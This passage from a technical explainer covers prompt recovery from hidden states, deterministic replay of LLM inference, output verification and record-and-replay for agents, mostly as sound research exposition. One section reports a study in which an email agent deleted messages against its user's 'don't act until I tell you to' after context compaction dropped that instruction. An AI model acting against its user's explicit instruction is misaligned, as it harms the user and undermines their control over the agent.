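and the prompts collide wherever $h$ is zero. Every component of the network is real-analytic, which means that around any point a convergent power series gives its value. Polynomials and exponentials have this property, and so does anything built from them by adding, multiplying, composing or dividing by something that is never zero. So $h$ has it too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.

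To show that $h$ is not zero everywhere, we need only one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, we can choose weights that pass the last token's vector through the network unchanged. If they differ earlier, we can choose weights that make the last position attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ. The set of weights under which these two prompts collide therefore has measure zero. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights under which any pair collides also has measure zero. Developers draw starting weights from continuous distributions, so the probability of drawing weights from this set is zero.

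That leaves training, which might push the weights into the colliding set. Each step of gradient descent applies the map

$$\phi(\theta) = \theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss and $\eta$ is a step size between 0 and 1. The determinant of this map's Jacobian measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near a point. The determinant is real-analytic and not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else the map is locally reversible and cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set with none. After any finite number of steps, the weights still have a continuous distribution, and the probability of a collision is still zero.

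The proof also needs real-analytic activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside each layer. All 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues checked, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, meet this requirement. Someone could still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting vector. Ordinary engineering is a more realistic source of exceptions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to every layer and notes that it does not cover training runs in which developers clip weights or gradients or update the weights at low precision.

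Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and Python code, compared the last-position hidden states of all 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. The threshold for a collision was $10^{-6}$, and the closest pair in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the final layer. Some of the closest pairs were pieces of code that differed only in the blank lines at the end. In a harsher test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states and added each token in the vocabulary to them in turn. They found no collisions among the more than 343 billion pairs this produced for Google's Gemma 3-1B. The tests still covered only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, so for trained models they support the theorem but don't prove that no collision exists.

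### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Only one prompt fits a hidden state, but we still need a way to find it. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are far too many possible 20-token prompts to test them all. SIPIT, an algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues published with the theorem, avoids this search by using the hidden states at every position of a layer.

Their example has a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, and the lost prompt is "a b". The hidden state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on a, b and c separately and compares each result with the stored state. Only a matches. It then runs the model on "a a", "a b" and "a c" and compares each state at the second position with the stored one. Only "a b" matches, so SIPIT recovers the prompt after at most six trials.

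SIPIT needs at most $T|\mathcal{V}|$ trials for a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, which is about a million for 20 tokens in GPT-2. It usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 20-token prompts to GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. An older method, which searches for a whole prompt by gradient descent, recovered nothing.

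SIPIT needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer. If only the last position's state survives, the theorem still guarantees a unique input, but Nikolaou and colleagues offer no efficient way to find it. SIPIT still works if the stored states contain small errors, as long as each error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates at that position.

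Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2 Small, using the first ten tokens of web pages. SIPIT tests real tokens throughout, but they let the unknown token be any vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model's hidden state matched the stored one. They then tested the nearest real tokens in order of distance. They recovered 66.9% of prompts in full with up to 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidate tokens, and 97.5% with up to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. SIPIT did better on a shared set of 100 prompts, recovering all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the more accurate version of the new method recovered 96% at about 31 seconds.

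With their method, an investigator could tell whether a recovery had succeeded without having the original text. After choosing a token, they fed it back through the model and measured how far the resulting state was from the stored one. This distance stayed around $10^{-11}$ for correct recoveries and jumped at the first wrong token, ending up about ten orders of magnitude higher. Most failures involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, whose vectors lie close together. The method recovered names, technical terms and digits much more reliably, which would help a shop find out whether its agent had read "14" or "30".

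### Where rounding breaks the guarantee

The theorem treats weights and hidden states as exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits if each takes 16 bits. Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes nearly 17 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible hidden states, so some of those prompts must share a final state whatever the weights are. The colliding prompts may all be gibberish, which would explain why no search has found them. SIPIT is less exposed to this problem because it has a full hidden state for each token it identifies.

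Engineers often round more coarsely than this to save memory, a practice called quantization. Von Strauss worked out how much rounding a set of hidden states can take. Let $m$ be the smallest distance between any two of them, and $\delta$ the gap between neighbouring values on the rounding grid. Rounding moves each of the $d$ numbers by at most $\delta/2$, so it moves the whole vector by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Two states cannot merge if each moves by less than half the distance between them, so rounding is safe if

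$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, $\sqrt{d}$ is 64, so the grid spacing must be 64 times smaller than the smallest distance. When von Strauss rounded the hidden states of sampled prompts to 8 bits per number, none collided. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in the instruction-tuned version of the model, mostly in the deeper layers. Each layer used a single grid stretched to fit the most extreme number, and a better rounding scheme might have caused fewer collisions.

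Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, which produces a slightly different network whose hidden states can still take many values. SIPIT recovered all 50 test prompts from each of two models with 4-bit weights.

### What is lost when the model picks a token

The step from the final hidden state to the probabilities can lose nothing at all. The model computes the score of token $i$ by multiplying the final hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ by a fixed vector of weights $\mathbf{w}_i$. At a temperature of 1, the sum in the softmax formula cancels when we compare two tokens:

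$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (\mathbf{w}_i - \mathbf{w}_j)\cdot\mathbf{h}$$

Each such ratio gives one linear equation in the $d$ unknown entries of $\mathbf{h}$, so $d$ independent equations determine $\mathbf{h}$. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to compress a model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary into a vector the size of the hidden state.

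The decoder then picks a token, and the output keeps almost nothing else from the hidden state. A Llama-3.1-8B token carries at most 17 bits, while the hidden state it is picked from takes up 65,536. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 different Wikipedia passages and ended each with a request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token was always "dog", yet no two of the final hidden states were close to identical. All 10,000 prompts could therefore be told apart from their hidden states, but not from the word "dog" alone.

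In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) measured the loss by attempting the same recovery with different amounts of information. They gave TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, prompts of up to three random tokens. With access to the weights, they searched for the prompt that would reproduce the recorded output. The table gives the share of prompts they recovered exactly within 1,000 search steps.

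| Recorded at each output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token only | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| The highest score | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
| The 100 highest scores | 91.8% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| All 50,257 scores | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

The full scores for one output token were far more useful for recovering prompts than the text of a hundred tokens. With a longer search, Skapars and colleagues recovered 79.5% of random prompts of up to ten tokens from the scores for a single output token, but only 3.6% from 25 tokens of text. The text search also assumed greedy decoding. If the model had sampled its tokens, even the correct prompt might not have reproduced the text.

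Trained inverters are second models that take in an output and guess the prompt. They do better on ordinary language because they learn which prompts people tend to write, so they rely on a prior, as Bayes' rule does when choosing among preimages. Nazir and colleagues trained one on two million instructions and gave it the probabilities from up to 64 output tokens. It recovered 51% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. The rate was 60% for programming requests but 13% for a set of general conversations. For the newer Llama 3 Instruct, the rate was about a third on instructions like those in the training set.

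Text alone can also give good results in favourable conditions. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a model to predict the previous token instead of the next one, so that it could start from a response and generate the prompt backwards. On prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens, it scored 65% on their exact-match measure for responses from Qwen3-0.6B Chat, a small model, and 17% for responses from Llama 2 7B Chat. These are probably not shares of prompts recovered whole, because such prompts would score 100% on their measure of overlapping tokens, and the scores on that measure were slightly lower, at 64% and 12%. They also count it as a success when the model finds a different prompt that leads to a similar response. This helps a developer who wants to block every prompt that leads to a harmful answer, but an investigator who needs to know which policy the agent read would have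 no way to choose between two plausible prompts.

An agent's context can be many thousands of tokens long, far longer than any text in these experiments. Skapars and colleagues recovered no prompts in full when they tested texts of 15 to 24 tokens containing invented personal details. An investigator also usually has only one output from the run. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes this case from the recovery of a developer's standing instructions, where an attacker can send new queries to collect many outputs from the same hidden text. The shop has only one decision to escalate, which either policy could have produced. A typical log also contains no probabilities.

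### What a summary leaves out

Information can also disappear before the model receives its prompt. An agent that works for hours will reach its model's maximum context length, and its software then compacts the conversation. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the software of OpenAI's coding agent Codex sends the whole history to the model with a fixed instruction to summarise it, and the summary replaces the history in later rounds. Most popular agents work in the same way, and others delete the parts that seem least important.

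*KVMem* (2026), a paper on agents' working memory, points out that two different histories can have the same summary. If a later question depends on a difference between them, neither the agent nor an investigator can answer it from the summary.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, showed how much this can matter. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and its software compacted the conversation into a summary once it passed 100,000 tokens. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a message that authorised no deletions prompted it to continue, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the user's instruction. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced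 the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so the missing instruction was a large part of the problem but not all of it.

In a wider test, the researchers planted instructions of this kind in long conversations. The compaction methods kept 17% of them on average. Software that kept only the five most recent turns lost almost all of the instructions planted at the start. Storing the instructions separately and adding them back after compaction preserved more than 90% of them.

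If someone ran SIPIT on hidden states from after the compaction, a perfect recovery would return the summary. In one of the email sessions, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, so the agent would appear to have done as it was told. Only a record from before the compaction would show that the user had forbidden it.

### When recovering the input is useful

If a log holds every token of the context and the weights still exist, replay regenerates all the hidden states, apart from small rounding differences between runs, so nobody needs to run the model backwards. Tokens also take up thousands of times less storage than hidden states.

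Inversion is useful only when someone has the hidden states but not the tokens. This could happen if a phone ran the first layers of a model and sent the results to a server that ran the rest, or if a provider deleted its customers' prompts but kept the stored states. That provider could still recover the prompts, and Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the same data-protection duties should apply to hidden states as to the text.

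They also present injectivity as a sound basis for studying how models work, since if an analysis fails to find some piece of information in the final state, the reason can't be that the network lost it. But injectivity also makes a successful search less informative, because the refund agent's final hidden state would encode the 14-day limit, the customer's name and the policy's punctuation whether or not they influenced the escalation.

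Finding a pattern in the hidden states that looks like a comparison of 28 with 14 would not prove that the agent compared them either. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can match any neural network to any algorithm if they place no limit on how complicated the matching may be. With a flexible enough matching, they could match the agent's network equally well to an algorithm that compares the two numbers and to one that ignores them.

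## Replaying a model's computation exactly

Replaying a model call often produces a different output, even when the log holds every token of the context and the weights still exist. This happens even at a temperature of zero, where the decoder is greedy and makes no random draws. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes 1,000 identical requests to the open model Qwen3-235B at a temperature of zero. Each asked for 1,000 tokens about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times.

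All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the point of saying where Feynman was born. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

### Sums that depend on their order

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. With three digits, adding 23.4 to 1,230 gives 1,250, because the remaining digits don't fit. Every addition rounds in this way, so the grouping of a sum can change its result:

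$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

On the left, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to a 21-digit number. On the right, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. When Thinking Machines Lab added one set of eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

A language model computes its scores through many long sums, usually on GPUs, chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Some GPU programs add up the results of parallel calculations as they arrive, in an unpredictable order. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the computation from context to scores typically includes no such programs, though they were a popular explanation for why the same input can produce different scores. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave bit-for-bit identical results.

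The main cause is the size of the batch. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number depends on the traffic at that moment. The GPU programs that carry out each operation, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If the request is alone in its batch, the kernel splits the sum between two of the GPU's processors to keep both busy, and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If there are four requests, both processors are already busy, so one of them adds all four numbers from left to right. Both methods are legitimate, but their results may differ in the last digits.

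Someone who knew every request on the server could therefore predict the result exactly, but it looks random to a customer, who knows only their own request. The same thing happens on servers that use CPUs instead of GPUs.

### From a rounding error to a different reply

A rounding error changes a greedy decoder's choice only if it is larger than the gap between the two best tokens. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient. If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny error can make the decoder choose "butter" instead.

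*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measures how common such near-ties are. Across 2.6 million token positions from three models, the two highest scores were within 0.1 of each other about 1% of the time. Moving a run to another type of GPU, at the usual 16-bit precision, typically changed the gap by 0.063. A reply of a thousand tokens would therefore have about ten positions where the chosen token could change. Cooper and colleagues also found that the share of positions at risk shrinks in proportion to the error, so ten times the precision gives a tenth as many changed tokens, and they disappear entirely only when the error is zero.

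*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested how far replies diverge after one token changes. The researchers ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two replies to a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

Rounding differences can also change sampled outputs, even when the seed is the same. Fu, Martínez and colleagues found in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) that batching caused token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 to vary significantly, and those near 0 or 1 to vary much less. In the toy example of the support agent, a draw between 0 and 0.637 produced an order lookup. If a rounding error moved the upper boundary to 0.636, a draw of 0.6365 from the same seed would produce an escalation instead.

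### Kernels that ignore the batch size

The most direct remedy is to write batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab did this for the three operations that involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which was the hardest. An ordinary attention kernel splits the earlier tokens into groups to keep the GPU busy, and the number of groups depends on how much other work there is. It might split 1,000 tokens into four groups of 250. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the group size instead, so it always splits 1,000 tokens into three groups of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

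Batch-invariant kernels were slower than ordinary ones. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds with ordinary kernels in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on servers. The same task took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a similar program. Zhao and colleagues found that throughput, the number of tokens a server produces per second, fell by up to 74%.

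A single request that needs a reproducible reply slows down every request in its batch. In a test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 needed a reproducible reply, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

Better engineering may remove much of the performance penalty. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on a family of large models, describes batch-invariant kernels for the whole computation and says they add minimal overhead. For attention, DeepSeek uses one kernel that handles a sequence on a single processor and another that spreads it over several, both designed to add numbers in the same order.

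More than batch size varies on a server. The server may process a long prompt whole or in chunks, and it may reuse stored results if an earlier request began with the same text. It also processes a prompt's tokens in parallel but generates the reply one token at a time. This last difference affects replay directly, because an investigator who already has the reply can save time by feeding it in all at once, which processes its tokens in parallel instead.

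Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether the reproducible modes of vLLM and SGLang give identical results under these variations. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations gave identical scores throughout. The fourth, a version of SGLang's mode, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between parallel and one-at-a-time processing. On Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations produced mismatches in every kind of test. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes its reproducible mode as beta.

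Qin and colleagues then built a server program, Vosti, that matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also proved by computer that its scores depend only on the request's own tokens, assuming the compiler and GPU behave as specified. Vosti generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but took longer than SGLang's reproducible modes to complete a simulated agent session. The proof covers only consistency, and Qin and colleagues point out that a program that gave every token a score of zero would also pass.

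### Generating quickly and checking afterwards

Most ordinary kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the batch has the same shape. Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, uses this by processing each prompt alone, then padding every batch to a fixed size while generating replies. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a similar method that lets the other requests in the batch change as long as the batch size and layout stay the same.

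Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, lets the batch vary and uses a fixed shape only for checking. In a small example with four tokens at a time, it works as follows:

1. It processes the prompt without mixing in other requests, which gives a reproducible first token.
2. It generates three more tokens at full speed, in whatever batches the traffic allows.
3. It feeds all four tokens back through the model in a batch of fixed shape, which gives a reference choice for each of the three and for the token after them.
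4. If all three match, it keeps them and the extra token. If the second differs, it keeps the first, substitutes the reference choice for the second, and discards the third.

The system also replaces the intermediate results stored during the fast pass with those from the check, because small errors in the fast-pass results could affect later tokens. The user sees only tokens that have passed the check.

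In practice the checks cover more tokens. An early mismatch means regenerating all the later tokens in the check, so in one test the share of tokens regenerated rose from 6.8% when checking 32 at a time to 46.4% when checking 256. But small checks use the GPU inefficiently, so LLM-42 checks short stretches of several requests together. In the test with 11 requests, it produced 911 tokens per second when one of them needed a reproducible reply. When every request needed one, it was still faster than SGLang's reproducible mode in all but one workload, where it was 6% slower.

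### Moving to a different GPU

An investigator may not have access to the type of GPU that handled the original request. Using greedy decoding at 16-bit precision, Cooper and colleagues found that for between 31% and 100% of the problems in a benchmark, the output text was not identical on all three types of Nvidia GPU they compared. One reason is that software libraries use different kernels for each type. Another is that tensor cores, the GPUs' specialised units for matrix multiplication, round in undocumented ways that differ between generations.

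ReproFuse replaces the kernels for the model's linear layers, the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation. For the sums in these multiplications, the new kernels avoid tensor cores and use a basic instruction whose result an industry standard specifies to the last bit. Their settings depend only on the dimensions of the matrices, whereas ordinary software often tests the speed of several options on the local GPU and keeps the fastest. The kernels split long sums at fixed points and add the parts in a fixed order for any batch of up to 64 requests.

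The linear layers then gave identical results on all three GPU types. In full runs of three models on four benchmarks, the text was the same across GPUs in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the twelfth, it differed on 0.08% of problems, which Cooper and colleagues traced to attention on the H100. ReproFuse doesn't replace the attention kernels, so a model's scores can still differ slightly between GPUs even when the tokens agree.

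ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier method that reduces errors by doing all its arithmetic in 32 bits. This comparison doesn't measure how much slower ReproFuse is than ordinary 16-bit serving. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the tensor cores' arithmetic bit for bit on an ordinary processor. That could allow a replay without the original GPU, though Cooper and colleagues put it at about ten times slower.

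| Method | What must stay the same | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Weights, GPU type, software and kernel settings | 34% longer on average in SGLang, minimal according to *DeepSeek-V4* |
| CoRun | The same, plus the padded batch size and the way GPUs share the model | 32.6 milliseconds for one generation step, against 19.4 with ordinary kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones |
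| LLM-42 | Weights, GPU type, software, the shape of the checking batch, and the settings for attention and for combining results across GPUs | 2% of throughput with one reproducible request in 11, up to 11% of tokens regenerated when all are |
| ReproFuse | Weights, software and kernel settings, but not the GPU type among the three tested | Faster than LayerCast, but slower arithmetic than tensor cores |

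With sampling, all four also need the same random numbers.

### What the log needs for one model call

For a bit-exact replay of one call, a log must hold:

- **The weights.** The log needs the exact version, not only the public model name, and its number format.
- **The full context.** This means the tokens that reached the model, after the software has filled in its templates. Llama 3.2's template inserts the date, and when Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, this alone caused differences on up to 37.6% of prompts.
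- **The decoder settings.** These include temperature, top-k, top-p and the rule for breaking ties.
- **The state of the random number generator.** A seed may not be enough, because on some servers the draw also depends on the request's place in the batch. SGLang's reproducible mode and CoRun tie the random numbers to the request itself.
- **The numerical software and hardware.** The result can depend on the versions of the server program, kernels and compiler, the type of GPU, and how many GPUs share the model.
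- **The batch conditions, if the kernels are not invariant.** These include the batch size at every step, how the server divided up the prompt, and which stored results it reused.

Replaying a mixture-of-experts model exactly may also require other customers' requests. These models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, and if the sub-networks have limited capacity, other customers' tokens can affect which ones a token reaches.

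A shop that uses a model through a provider's API can record the context it sent and the settings it requested, but only the provider can record the GPU type and batch conditions. Even a perfect replay of the call would not restore the earlier state of the order database or the policy store.

### Checking an output without reproducing it

When an exact replay is impossible, it may still be possible to check whether a recorded output is plausible. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with the model's weights and the original seed. It relies on a common sampling method. For each token, the decoder multiplies a random number $g_i$ by the temperature and adds the result to the token's score $z_i$. It then picks the token with the highest total, which gives each token the same probability of being picked as softmax does.

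The checker feeds the prompt and the recorded reply through the model in one go and regenerates the random numbers from the seed. At each position it compares the recorded token $t^*$ with the token $\hat{t}$ that it would have picked itself:

$$\delta = (z_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (z_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

Suppose the support agent's random numbers, at a temperature of 1, are 0.20 for looking up the order, 1.40 for escalating, 0.30 for asking for clarification and 0.10 for denying the request. The totals are 2.70, 2.75, 1.30 and −0.90, so the checker picks escalation. If the logged action is "escalate", $\delta$ is zero. If it is "look up the order", $\delta$ is 0.05, which rounding errors could explain. If it is "deny the request", $\delta$ is 3.65, and something else must have gone wrong.

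The checker always uses the recorded tokens as context, so one changed token doesn't spoil the comparison for the rest of the reply. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Smaller faults show up only in the average over many tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the table gives the probability that a faulty batch of tokens scores worse than a correct one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

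| Fault | 1 token | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.569 | 0.9999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.528 | 0.978 | 0.9993 | 1.000 |
| Stored attention values rounded to 8 bits | 0.511 | 0.832 | 0.922 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.501 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.769 |

Runs on several types of GPU counted as correct in these tests, which made small faults harder to distinguish from harmless variation. When the checker used the same set-up as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even a wrong temperature setting.

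A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of hidden states that the provider saves during the run. It detected 4-bit rounding almost perfectly from two tokens. But it doesn't check the sampling, so a provider could write any text it liked, run the correct model over it and pass.

For the shop, the method would be more useful for testing the provider than for settling a single case. A short message that escalates a refund has too few tokens to reveal a subtle fault, although a large $\delta$ on one of them would be suspicious. Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on five providers of Llama 3.1 8B, using greedy decoding, which needs no seeds. Three providers' outputs diverged noticeably from the reference, but two of the three were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. Outsiders can't use the method on a model whose weights are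 secret.

### One exact run or many sampled ones

Joshi and colleagues argue that the goal should be what they call distributional reproducibility rather than exact reproducibility. Individual replies may vary, but each kind of reply keeps the same frequency. A language model defines a probability for every possible reply, so fixing one reply per prompt hides the others, including rare but dangerous ones.

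Their evidence includes a test of 17 models on four language tasks, with the original questions and reworded versions. They compared a single greedy answer with the majority vote of ten sampled answers. Claude's accuracy on the reworded questions was 79% to 82% of its accuracy on the originals with greedy decoding, and 85% to 91% with the majority vote.

This comparison changes both the number of answers and how the model picks them, so voting may explain some of the improvement. Batch-invariant kernels also work with sampling, so the comparison doesn't test them. The example in vLLM's documentation uses a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed, and a developer could draw ten answers with ten seeds and later replay each exactly. The results are a good reason not to judge a model by one greedy answer, but they aren't a reason to avoid making its arithmetic reproducible. Joshi and colleagues call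 deterministic modes indispensable for debugging and for checking that an update hasn't broken anything.

Suppose the toy support agent, which has a 20.2% chance of escalating, escalated a case. Replaying that call 1,000 times with the recorded random numbers would produce 1,000 escalations, which confirms what happened but doesn't show how unusual it was. With fresh random numbers, about 202 of the 1,000 runs would escalate and 637 would look up the order. The shop could use these runs to estimate how likely each outcome was, but not to tell which one its customer had received.

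## Restoring an agent and its surroundings

To replay the refund agent's whole run, not just its model calls, the shop needs to know what the search and the order lookup returned on day 28. To try a different search, it also needs the policy store as it was that day.

### Recording only what comes in

Programmers faced a similar problem long before there were agents, because some bugs show up only once in many runs. Developers at Mozilla built a tool called rr that records a program's run on Linux so they can replay it repeatedly. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains that rr relies on processors being mostly deterministic. It draws a boundary around the program, records what crosses it, and lets the processor recompute everything inside during replay.

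The boundary lies between the program and the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program needs the kernel for anything from outside, such as the contents of a file, a message from the network or the time, and it makes each request through a system call. Recording and replay work as follows:

1. During recording, the kernel carries out each system call as usual, and rr saves every change that the call makes to the program's memory and registers.
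2. During replay, rr stops the program at the same call, skips the call, and writes the saved changes into memory.
3. The program carries on from there and does its own calculations afresh.

If two threads of a program write to the same memory, the result can depend on the order of the writes. rr therefore runs one thread at a time and records when it switches. To find the same moment during replay, it counts how many conditional branches the program has executed and compares the processor's registers. It also has to intercept the few processor instructions that read a clock or produce random numbers.

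On four of five test workloads, recording took 1.49 to 1.79 times as long as an ordinary run, and replay took 0.72 to 1.56 times as long. The fifth workload, which builds software using thousands of short-lived processes in parallel, took almost eight times as long to record.

Replay can recover values that nobody thought to log. In *OmniLink* (2026), which describes a tool for finding bugs in concurrent programs, the researchers make an rr recording alongside their own log, pause the replay at a timestamp from the log, and inspect values that the log doesn't contain.

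If the shop had run its agent's software under rr, the recording would contain the search results and the order record. It would also contain the model's replies, because they arrive over the network from the provider's machines. A replay would therefore need no model calls, and small numerical differences between runs of the model wouldn't matter. The software would assemble the same context, including the 14-day policy, even if the shop had never logged it. The replay would also show whether the case reached the staff queue because the model chose to escalate or because a timeout triggered a fallback.

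But rr doesn't rebuild the program's surroundings. During replay, it supplies the results it recorded instead of carrying out file system operations again. The replay therefore contains only the one set of search results that the agent received from the policy store. If a developer changes the search query, the recording contains no results for the new query.

### Snapshots and journals

To try a different search, the shop needs a snapshot, which is a copy of the state at one moment. A third kind of record is a journal, an ordered list of events or changes. If each entry also includes the value the change replaced, someone can work backwards through the journal, just as they can use the remainders to run the halving machine backwards. The table applies each method to the refund run.

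| Method | What the shop saves | What it can do later | What it still cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and replay | Everything that enters the agent's software, including search results and model replies | Re-run the software and inspect any value at any step | Learn what another search would have returned |
| Snapshot | The policy store, the order database and the agent's own state just before the search | Continue from that point, with the same search or another one | Learn what the original run did after the snapshot |
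| Event journal | The search, the lookup and the escalation, with their results | See what happened and in what order | Recover values that no entry contains |
| Undo journal | The old contents of each file or record before a change | Put the old contents back | Undo changes that bypassed the journal |

Checkpoints and replay work well together. The rr project page explains that a debugger can appear to run a program backwards by restoring an earlier checkpoint and replaying forwards to the desired point. O'Callahan and colleagues report that creating a checkpoint typically takes less than ten milliseconds. It is this quick because a replay never interacts with the outside world, so the checkpoint can leave most of it out. If an agent is to do new things from a snapshot, the snapshot must include the outside world too.

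### Running new code on an old run

In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) built a recorder to help developers find out whether a repair would have prevented a past failure. It saves the input, the output and details such as the model version at each boundary, which is any point where an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses which step to run next. In a full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output. In a cut-point replay, the developer picks some boundaries to run live with new code, and the rest return their recorded outputs.

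In one of the six test cases, an agent issues a refund whose amount matches the order's ID number, and the developer repairs this by capping refunds. A cut-point replay takes the model's faulty request from the record and passes it to the new refund tool, so the developer can see whether the cap blocks it. A full replay can't test the repair because it returns the old, unsafe result regardless of the new code.

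To see how sensitive these tests were, Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing one comparison with another. The cut-point tests flagged 51 of the changes, and tests based on full replay flagged none. Another 110 changes made no difference on the one input that each recording contained, so no test built from these recordings could have flagged them. The other 31 altered only details that the tests were designed to ignore, and the tools still blocked the unsafe action. The cases were short and used simulated models, and the researchers wrote the repairs and tests together. The results therefore show that the method works as designed, but not how many real failures it would catch.

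The late refund is a harder case. If the shop repairs its search and runs it live, the search returns the 30-day policy. The recorded model reply was based on the 14-day policy, so the shop has to call the model again. The agent might then look up something it never looked up on day 28. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed list of recorded tool responses isn't enough once an agent makes different calls. Researchers then need a frozen copy of the environment, or a rule for handling calls that match nothing in the record.

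A replay feature can do less than its name suggests. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agents whose "exact" mode reports whether the record contains a fixed software environment and a seed for every model call, but doesn't run anything. The recorder doesn't guarantee byte-exact replay for remote models, since providers change them.

### What a restore cannot reach

An agent's software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, because the context is only data. But it can restore the state of the world only in part, as Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Revisable by Design*. They sort an agent's actions into four classes, which the table illustrates with things a refund agent might do.

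| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Leaves the world unchanged | Searching the policies |
| Reversible | Another action restores exactly what was there before | Marking an order as "under review" |
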